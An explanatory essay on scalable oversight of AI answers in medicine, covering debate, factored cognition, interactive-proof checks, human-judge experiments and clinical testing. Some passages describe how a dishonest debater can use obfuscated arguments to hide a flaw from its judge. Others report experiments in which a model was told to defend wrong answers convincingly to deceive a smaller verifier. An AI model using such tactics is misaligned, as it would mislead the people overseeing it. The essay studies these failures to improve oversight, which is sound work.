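Disagreement between models can show which reasoning steps need checking. On a claim about early HIV treatment, GPT-5.5, Qwen and Gemma mostly or always counted two papers on the same trial as separate trials, while Llama-3.1-8B never did. A majority vote would have overruled Llama, but reporting the split would have shown a clinician the specific point to check, which was whether both papers described the same trial.

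## Questioning the model and staging debates

When models disagree about whether two papers describe the same trial, a clinician can read both papers. If models had disagreed in 2019 about whether mutated blood cells could inflame a man's cartilage, she would have had no papers to consult, but she could still have questioned the models, or had one argue against the other, and judged the exchange herself.

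The strongest case for decomposition rests on exchanges like this, which don't require a publication. A claim may be too hard for an overseer to judge whole, but a model can break it into smaller and smaller parts until each is simple enough for her. If every claim splits into four and the splitting goes five levels deep, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 claims at the bottom, but she doesn't have to judge them all. An opponent who knows where the argument is weak can lead her through five splits to a single claim. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on is ultimately based on something a human fully understood.

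### Claim 6 in a debate

The two main ways to divide the work are factored cognition and debate. In factored cognition, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines it, a human splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time, other people or copies of a model do the subtasks, and somebody combines the results. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two models take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes illustrates the difference with the task of choosing a destination. In debate, the user has two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal, instead of handing out all the subtasks.

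Suppose the doctor in 2019 had tried both methods on claim 6 of the imagined VEXAS answer, that one acquired mutation in an X-linked gene explained everything wrong with the man. With factored cognition, she might have sent four questions to four specialists:

- Can a mutation in one blood stem cell spread to a large share of a man's blood cells?
- Can blood cells with such a mutation inflame cartilage?
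- Can the same mutation enlarge red cells and leave vacuoles in the marrow?
- Is there a reason to suspect the X chromosome in particular?

A haematologist could have answered yes to the question about spread. Nobody knew the answers about cartilage and vacuoles, and the answer about the X chromosome was no. Together, these answers would have led to the verdict that the claim was unproven, which was correct but not very helpful.

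A debate could have gone like this:

1. The doctor asks what explains the illness. Model A proposes an acquired mutation in an X-linked gene, and model B proposes copper deficiency.
2. A supports its answer with subclaims, including that men have only one X chromosome, so a single mutation there can be enough.
3. B picks the subclaim that A will have most trouble defending. It objects that a single mutation on another chromosome can also cause disease, so having one X chromosome doesn't single out the X.
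4. A has to support the disputed subclaim with smaller ones. It has none to offer and loses this branch.
5. A then attacks B's answer at the step from weakened cartilage to inflamed cartilage, and B can't support that either.
6. The doctor decides which model did better.

She would have found the weak step in each argument within minutes. She might also have chosen copper, since A had lost at least as plainly as B. A model that predicted this attack would have done better to claim only that an acquired mutation in some gene was responsible, which was also true and easier to defend. Debate can therefore push a model towards claims no stronger than its reasons support, but it can't settle whether mutated blood cells inflame cartilage if neither model has that information.

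In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and changed the rules as they found problems. One change deals with arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false. Each round now also includes the question of which answer is better given the claims made so far, and a debater can choose to argue about that. A debater could then challenge the causal claim of the doctor who blamed penicillin for a rash that appeared before the drug was given, even if nobody disputed that the patient had the rash and took penicillin.

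Another change concerns probabilities, which matter more in diagnosis than in most debates. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater's figures over the other's, which penalizes overconfidence heavily in the rare cases where the claim is false.

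### Judges who see one step each

In an early test of factored cognition, William Saunders and colleagues (2020) at the research organisation Ought asked an expert to read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

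The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full trees and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and judges disagreed widely about the same step. With a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if its 25th-percentile estimate exceeded 50%, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance was about 10 with the best settings and 1.4 with the ordinary rule, so a reader who didn't know how well the settings suited the material could conclude almost nothing from an acceptance.

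In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited about its politics. He actually admired its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

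The VEXAS answer had a similar gap where it jumped to the X chromosome. Letting the opponent explain an objection in words, as Ought proposed and as debate allows, would probably have helped in both cases. Other failures would be harder to fix. Some false claims rested on a short quotation that looked convincing until one read the whole review, where the words that corrected it were scattered over several thousand characters. The same problem can arise in medical charts, when one note supports a diagnosis and small details in twenty others count against it.

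The judges were amateurs, and the trees were very small, with about four steps each. The experiment shows that people can judge each piece of an argument in good faith and still accept a conclusion that the pieces don't support, but it doesn't show that splitting arguments must fail.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this with what they call an obfuscated argument. The debater starts with an answer and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost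 anything. The opponent knows that the argument contains a mistake but can't locate it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, though mathematical tests show it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these assertions must be false, but anyone who could always tell which is false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so hard. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked like honest ones.

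Suppose such an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise she sees ten correct steps and two debaters who disagree about whether the rest can be trusted, which is also what she would see if the argument were sound.

A long defence of the copper diagnosis could work this way, running from the enzyme to collagen, from collagen to damaged cartilage, and through a dozen immune signals to inflammation. A rheumatologist might doubt the argument because she has never seen copper deficiency inflame anyone's ears, yet be unable to name the false step. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson in understandable steps, partly because their confidence comes from experience and not from an argument. Debate would undervalue that kind of knowledge, which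 makes up much of a diagnostician's skill.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. The VEXAS answer had only seven claims, so a doctor could read them all, but nobody knew whether the decisive step was true, and a shorter argument would not have solved that problem.

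### Betting on the flaw instead of finding it

The 2018 mathematical argument for debate assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs a far smaller, polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

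*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and has hidden the false one so well that neither it nor the estimator can find it. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. The prover can't gain by disputing these figures because, as far as it can tell, each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The estimator has expressed the right amount of doubt without locating the error. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of subclaims, which is 0.01 here.

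The guarantee needs a stability condition, which is roughly that small errors like these in the subclaims' probabilities would not change the verdict. Whether a diagnostic argument meets this condition depends on its structure. If an argument is a chain of 20 independent steps that must all hold, the chain holds with probability 0.82 when each step has probability 0.99, but only 0.44 when each has 0.96. An error of three percentage points per step therefore reverses the verdict. By contrast, if an argument has three independent lines of evidence and any one would be enough, lowering the probability that each is sound from 0.80 to 0.77 only lowers the probability that at least one is sound from 0.992 to 0.988.

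A diagnosis could be stable if several unrelated findings support it and none of them is indispensable. Neither of the 2019 diagnoses was stable, because each depended on one step to which reasonable specialists could have assigned almost any probability. The proof shows that obfuscation has a remedy in principle, but it doesn't establish how often real arguments are stable, or whether medicine can use the remedy.

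The theory also relies on the human judge in a way that suits medicine badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. But a doctor's opinion in 2019 about whether mutated blood cells inflame cartilage could easily have been wrong.

### Accepting a claim after enough checks

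Zhang and colleagues ask when a reviewer who makes mistakes can accept a model's claim if she couldn't have produced the argument for it. They adapt interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw selects a violated requirement with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model does.

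Every check has two numbers. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she does so. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and any failed check ends the review with a rejection. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the rate of false acceptance she will tolerate. For a 5% rate, the score must reach 20. She rejects the claim if she runs out of rounds before then.

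The rule works because the score can't grow on average when the claim is false. It is multiplied by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise falls to zero. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked. A claim that was very unlikely to begin with may still be doubtful after it passes, because the score isn't the probability that the claim is true.

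This protection also raises the risk of rejecting true claims. In each round, the model must give an adequate answer (probability at least *a*) and the reviewer must check it correctly (probability at least *c*). If these values hold in every round, a true claim is accepted after *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

Suppose each check exposes a false claim with probability 0.1. After 29 independent checks, a false claim survives with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the bound rises to 0.901²⁹, or 4.9%, so 29 checks are still enough to keep it below 5%. But even if the model always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 75% chance (0.99²⁹) of passing all 29 checks. The next table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker checks.

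| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Passed checks needed for 5% | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 302 | 5% |

With the weakest checks, the guarantee for a true claim is no better than the limit on a false one, so the review is useless. Zhang and colleagues give a similar case, in which a schedule has 100 requirements and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The schedule needs to pass more than 300 checks, but the reviewer has time for only 20.

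Splitting a review into small checks can still beat a single large one. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a person verifies the product of two matrices. Redoing the multiplication would expose any error, but the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five simpler random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, lower that limit to 3.3% and still pass a correct product at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliability figures and didn't measure them in people. If the multiplication were somewhat easier, the single check would also meet the 5% target.

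### What could expose a false diagnosis

The guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. For the schedule, this comes from a complete list of requirements, because every faulty schedule must break at least one of them. Nobody has such a list for a novel diagnosis.

A doctor could check the findings that an answer attributes to a patient against his chart. If one of ten findings is invented, a random check exposes it with probability 0.1. She would do better to check all ten, which takes 10 checks instead of 29 random ones. This lets an invented finding through about 1% of the time and passes a correct list about 90% of the time. Neither method tests the diagnosis. The copper diagnosis fitted a man whose findings were all real, so no number of these checks would have exposed it.

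She could instead question the model about its reasoning and estimate from past cases how often such questions expose a wrong diagnosis. Even if they had exposed 30% of past errors, that average wouldn't support the guarantee, because the probability has to hold for each false claim, however the model might answer. Questions may rarely expose a wrong diagnosis that the model can defend fluently.

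Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer follow her suspicions by mixing free questions with random reference checks, as long as she fixes the chance of a reference check before each round. If half the rounds are random checks that expose a false claim with probability 0.1, her guaranteed chance of exposing it is 0.05 per round, and the number of rounds rises from 29 to 60. Without any reference checks, she has no guaranteed chance of exposing it. Zhang and colleagues accept that when the evidence is unavailable, dialogue may help a reviewer but can't certify a claim.

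The best checks for errors were sequencing the man's blood cells for claim 6 and measuring his copper for the rival diagnosis. A debate could have led the doctor to order both tests, but neither model could have supplied the results.

### Simulations with a model as the reviewer

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model, the prover, defends an answer and another, the verifier, challenges the weakest part of the argument, then accepts or rejects the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set from which they used 513. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer throughout and the verifier accepted it.

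| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

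When GPT-5.4-mini accepted an answer, the odds that the answer was right rose by a factor of about 12. On the harder questions, acceptance by Haiku slightly lowered those odds, though the difference could be chance. Haiku had been a useful verifier for the same prover on easier questions, so a verifier that works well on familiar material may not do so on unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the verifier challenged only the claims it partly understood.

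They also told Sonnet to defend answers it knew were wrong. Haiku accepted 12 of these 198 answers, and 18 when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. This is a fairly good result against deliberate deception, but these were the questions Haiku was competent to judge. None of these runs used the scoring rule or the random checks, so they don't test the guarantee.

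### People judging a model's medical answers

The best experimental evidence on human judges comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. Their questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. They pooled the results, so there is no separate figure for surgery. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

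In one study, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, for a median of about seven minutes per problem. They couldn't look anything up, much like Bowman and colleagues' participants. Their accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had always accepted the model's original answer. Half of them had first read arguments from the model for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, and left the probabilities they gave somewhat less accurate. It helped on the questions that the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

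Participants overruled a wrong original answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In 40, they found a contradiction in its answers, pieced together the right answer from several questions, or both. Questioning can therefore expose errors when a model's answers are inconsistent, but participants would find no contradiction if the answers followed consistently from a mistaken theory.

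The result also casts doubt on the gains Bowman and colleagues reported. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that on factual exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Much of the gain could have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy fails on a novel diagnosis because the overseer doesn't already know the answer.

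In the other study, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert.

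Searching made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims around it. If so, a checker that marks five of an answer's seven claims as supported could make a doctor too confident in the other two.

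The researchers also tried automated decompose-then-verify, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web searches. It did no better than asking a model the question directly.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that accuracy is the wrong way to judge these methods, because a judge who always believes the model will be accurate as long as models are mostly truthful, but isn't overseeing anything. They measure how much better a model does with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. On 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as judge, debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single model did worse than giving the judge no help at all, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to mislead. By this standard, the improvement on wrong answers after people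 had read both sides matters more than the unchanged average. But nobody has shown that the mathematics result carries over to medicine, and when copies of DeepSeek-R1 debated medical texts in He and colleagues' tests, they raised more false alarms.

The judges in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies lacked knowledge that other people had. Experts had verified the answers, and the surgery and law questions came from specialist materials. Ten more people did the web research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen one, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, so a determined reader could find most of the answers. These experiments therefore measured how well people judge a model when they can find the evidence. They did not include a claim like the VEXAS diagnosis in 2019, for which even the most determined reader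 would have found no published evidence.

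## Testing the conclusion on patients and over time

The doctor in 2019 could have found the weak step in each diagnosis by reading and questioning, but she needed samples from the patient to learn which diagnosis was right. Tests on patients can also overturn an argument that has no obvious weak step. In the 1980s, cardiologists had good reasons to think certain drugs would save lives after a heart attack, but a trial showed the drugs were killing people.

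### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats. Doctors therefore expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths.

The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. It enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, to see whether any worked. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication of the results, reports that 2,309 patients entered this phase. Heart monitors showed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients went on to the double-blind comparison with a placebo. Of these, 272 were in the comparison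 for a third drug, moricizine. The table gives the results for the rest after an average of ten months.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

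Both premises were true. The extra beats do predict sudden death, and the trial admitted only patients in whom a drug had suppressed them. The mistake was inferring that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. If the beats had merely been a sign of damaged heart muscle, removing them would not have changed the death rate. Deaths rose, so the drugs must also have done harm, probably through another mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply left by the heart attack. A claim checker in 1986 would have found support for both premises and no trial that contradicted the conclusion.

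*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors then made a similar leap in the opposite direction by extending the warning against flecainide to other heart conditions, such as cardiomyopathy, without direct evidence of harm in those patients. Howick and Aronson, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Steel, warn that using a mechanism to extend a result to new patients can be circular, because researchers may already need to know what the treatment does to those patients to know that the mechanism works the same way in them.

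### Whether a mechanism counts as evidence

The argument for these drugs is an example of mechanistic reasoning, which *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) describes as a chain of inferences from a treatment, through mechanisms in the body, to an outcome that patients care about. Howick cites an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

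Such failures help explain why evidence-based medicine ranks this kind of reasoning so low. According to Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts it on the bottom level of its hierarchy, and a hierarchy used for teaching at SUNY Downstate puts animal and test-tube research below opinions. Williamson objects to this ranking. In 2007, he and Federica Russo put forward the Russo-Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it.

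Williamson argues that correlations have many explanations besides causation, including chance, bias and a common cause. In his example, two large studies linked the heaviest mobile phone use to certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer found little evidence of a mechanism. It judged chance or bias the most likely explanation but did not rule out a causal link.

Howick replies that a good trial is often enough. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Demanding a mechanism can also lead to deaths. Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented fatal infections after childbirth, but doctors rejected it because there was no germ theory yet to explain it, and women arguably died as a result.

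Williamson and Howick disagree less than they appear to. Williamson requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and he thinks a randomised trial can supply that evidence, so aspirin is not a counterexample to his view. But if the same trial can establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little when the trial is good, which is roughly Howick's complaint.

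A novel synthesis usually has the opposite problem, a proposed mechanism but no trial. Williamson would not yet consider such a synthesis established. Howick would occasionally accept a mechanism without a trial, if researchers have identified every relevant link and know how each link behaves under treatment, and if the reasoning allows for complexity and chance. His example is a large goitre that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy is generally safe and shrinks goitres, so it should make breathing easier, and a later trial found that it did.

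Few new claims are that simple. The argument for giving the 2019 patient copper fails Howick's first condition, because nobody had shown that a lack of copper inflames cartilage. The hypothesis was still worth testing, since the blood test was cheap.

### Tests that separate rival diagnoses

To test a novel claim, a doctor needs to find an observable result that follows from it but not from rival claims. For the man in 2019, that meant measuring his copper or sequencing his blood cells, as proposed in claim 7. Some AI systems, such as MAI-DxO, already choose tests, so a doctor could ask the model that proposed the diagnosis for a test that might refute it.

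To tell whether the man had acquired a mutation or inherited it, the laboratory would have to sequence both his blood and a tissue that the disease had spared, such as skin.

| Blood cells | Skin cells | What this means for claim 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated | Normal | He acquired the mutation, as the claim predicts |
| Mutated | Mutated | He probably inherited it, so the claim is wrong |
| Normal | Normal | The claim is probably wrong, unless sequencing missed the mutation |

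The first result would support claim 6 less than it seems, because the claim didn't name a gene, and older people often have acquired mutations in their blood. Suppose sequencing finds an acquired X-linked mutation in 90% of men for whom the claim is true and 10% of similar men for whom it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so finding such a mutation would raise the claim's probability from 1% to only about 8%.

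If the claim had named UBA1, it would have been less probable at the start, perhaps 1 in 10,000. But Beck and colleagues found large shares of cells with UBA1 mutations in only three of 141,600 people. Using that as the rate of false positives, the likelihood ratio is about 42,000, and a positive result raises the probability to about 81%. A model that makes a more specific prediction therefore takes a bigger risk and earns more credit if the test bears it out. (The model in the example had no grounds for naming UBA1, and a lucky guess would have earned the same credit.)

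Copper results take days and sequencing usually takes weeks, so these are the fastest tests of a diagnosis. But they can mislead people about the model's accuracy if doctors order them only when they believe the model. Suppose a model suggests a certain disease in 100 of 1,000 patients. Sixty of the 100 have it, and so do 40 of the other 900. If doctors test only the 100, they will find only the 60 cases the model suggested, and it will appear to miss none when it has missed 40%. Testing a random 90 of the other 900 would find about four cases and show that the model misses some.

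ThinkRare, an algorithm at a children's hospital in Ontario, looks for children who may have an undiagnosed rare disease. According to JMIR, it has prompted sequencing that led to 21 diagnoses, with a reported success rate of 70%, but that rate can't show how many affected children the algorithm missed.

### Treating the patient and watching

When no test separates the diagnoses, a doctor can treat one of them and see whether the patient improves. This takes weeks or months, and the result is often weak evidence because people also recover without treatment. They tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the doctor does. If 80% of patients improve when the diagnosis is right and 40% improve when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and improvement raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 18%. Improvement on steroids is especially weak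 evidence because they relieve many inflammatory diseases.

A doctor can make the result more informative by writing down beforehand what should improve, by when, and what would make her stop. She also has to choose the right outcome to measure. The first phase of the arrhythmia trial was a monitored trial of treatment, and 75% of the patients passed it because their heart recordings improved. The drugs then killed some of them. No doctor could have detected this by watching her own patient, because a death after a heart attack looks much the same whether or not a drug caused it.

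An N-of-1 trial, a randomised trial in a single patient, is less likely to mistake spontaneous recovery for a treatment effect. The patient goes through pairs of periods, one on treatment and one on placebo, in random order within each pair and preferably without knowing which is which, and records symptoms throughout. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that the patient does better on it in all *n* pairs is 0.5ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three pairs and about 3% for five. With two-week periods, five pairs take 20 weeks.

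Wood, Howard and colleagues (2020) combined 60 such trials in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*. The participants had all stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, they spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four without tablets, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 16.3 on statins, 15.4 on placebo and 8.0 without tablets. Most of the side effects therefore came from taking a tablet, whether or not it contained a statin. Without the placebo months, the improvement when patients stopped the statin would have seemed to show that the drug was the cause.

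For questions about treatment, the Oxford hierarchy ranks N-of-1 trials at the top and mechanism-based reasoning at the bottom. A note in the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *The Oxford Levels of Evidence 2* clarifies that a single N-of-1 trial also qualifies for the top rank, not only a systematic review of them. The ranking makes sense because the trial measures the effect in the person who will take the treatment.

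The method needs a stable condition and a treatment whose effects come and go quickly. It might settle the grapefruit question for one person with epilepsy, who could eat grapefruit in some weeks and not in others while a doctor measured the drug in her blood. It would not have suited the man in 2019. Copper stays in the body after a patient stops taking it, so it would still have been present during the placebo periods, and VEXAS could have done irreversible damage during the trial.

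Researchers need a prospective study to test the general part of a claim. For claim 6, they could enrol every man with inflamed cartilage and macrocytic anaemia at several hospitals, sequence them all, and record the model's diagnoses before any results came back. They could then count the diagnoses the model got wrong as well as those it got right. The study would take years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If doctors could see the model's diagnoses during the study, they might treat patients differently and change the outcomes the researchers wanted to measure. The choice of patients matters too, since VEXAS was far rarer among patients chosen for vacuoles alone than among men who also had inflammation and blood abnormalities.

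### Diagnoses for long-unexplained illness

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, in which an AI model helped to diagnose patients whose illness specialists had failed to explain. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave o3 Deep Research, a model that can search the literature, anonymised data on 376 unsolved cases. The data included standardised symptom descriptions and a table of each patient's unusual genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. The model proposed a genetic explanation for each case and set out its evidence. Physicians eventually established diagnoses in 18 cases (4.8%).

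At least two researchers reviewed each proposal. A proposal counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory confirmed that the patient had the variant, and the clinical team told the family. The experts judged whether the variant caused the illness by applying the standard criteria that clinical laboratories use.

One of the patients, Kyra, first showed muscle weakness at age nine and learned just before her 28th birthday that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) tells her story, but describes the study as a review of 18 patients, which leaves out the 358 who still have no diagnosis.

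Seven of the 18 diagnoses were what OpenAI calls rediscoveries, meaning someone had already made the diagnosis elsewhere but it was missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new to everyone. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence because other clinicians had reached the same answers independently.

The clearest example of a discriminating test involved a young patient with early psychosis. The model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and proposed a deletion on that chromosome that the input data didn't list. New sequencing found the deletion. If the readings had simply been poor, the sequencing would have refuted the proposal.

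However, this deletion was already a known cause of disease, and in several other cases public databases already listed the variant as harmful. Nobody has yet confirmed the model's most novel proposal, that a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 could cause vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the model can find overlooked knowledge than that it can reason beyond what is known.

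The researchers also didn't measure how many false leads the experts had to review, so we can't calculate from the 18 diagnoses how often the model's proposals were right. They had no comparison group in which specialists re-examined the same cases without the model, which matters because reanalysis often succeeds simply because knowledge has advanced. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports that reanalysis helped to diagnose more than 500 patients from 6,004 families in the European Solve-RD project. The patients differed, so the two yields aren't comparable, but older software can clearly help find some of these diagnoses. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested were less accurate than traditional tools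 for diagnosing rare diseases.

### New uses for existing drugs

AI systems have also proposed new uses for approved drugs, and large trials tested one of these proposals. In February 2020, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help people with Covid-19. They had searched a large database of medical relationships that the company BenevolentAI built, partly by applying machine learning to the literature. They argued that the drug might keep the virus out of lung cells and reduce the inflammation the virus causes.

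The British RECOVERY trial later randomised 8,156 hospital patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those given baricitinib died, compared with 14% of those who received usual care alone. Unlike the arrhythmia trial, where true premises had led to a false conclusion, this trial supported the conclusion even though part of the reasoning for it may be wrong. Calming inflammation could account for the whole benefit, and counting deaths can't show whether the drug also kept the virus out of cells.

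Laboratory results leave more of the argument untested. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments, and the drug made cultured retinal cells better at clearing debris. Concluding that it would preserve patients' sight still requires inferring an outcome from a marker, the same kind of inference that failed for encainide and flecainide.

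### Backtesting on old literature

Trials are too slow and expensive to test most of a model's new claims. Backtesting instead checks whether claims that had no support at some earlier date turned out to be right. It could work as follows for claims like the general part of claim 6.

1. Choose a date, such as the end of 2018, and collect only documents published before it.
2. Give a model these documents and ask it to explain a large set of unsolved findings.
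3. Run a retrieval-based checker on its answers and keep the claims for which the checker finds no evidence either way.
4. Decide which later findings would count as support or refutation.
5. Score the claims against everything published since.
6. Do the same for claims from another source, such as specialists or a simple program that pairs diseases with genes.

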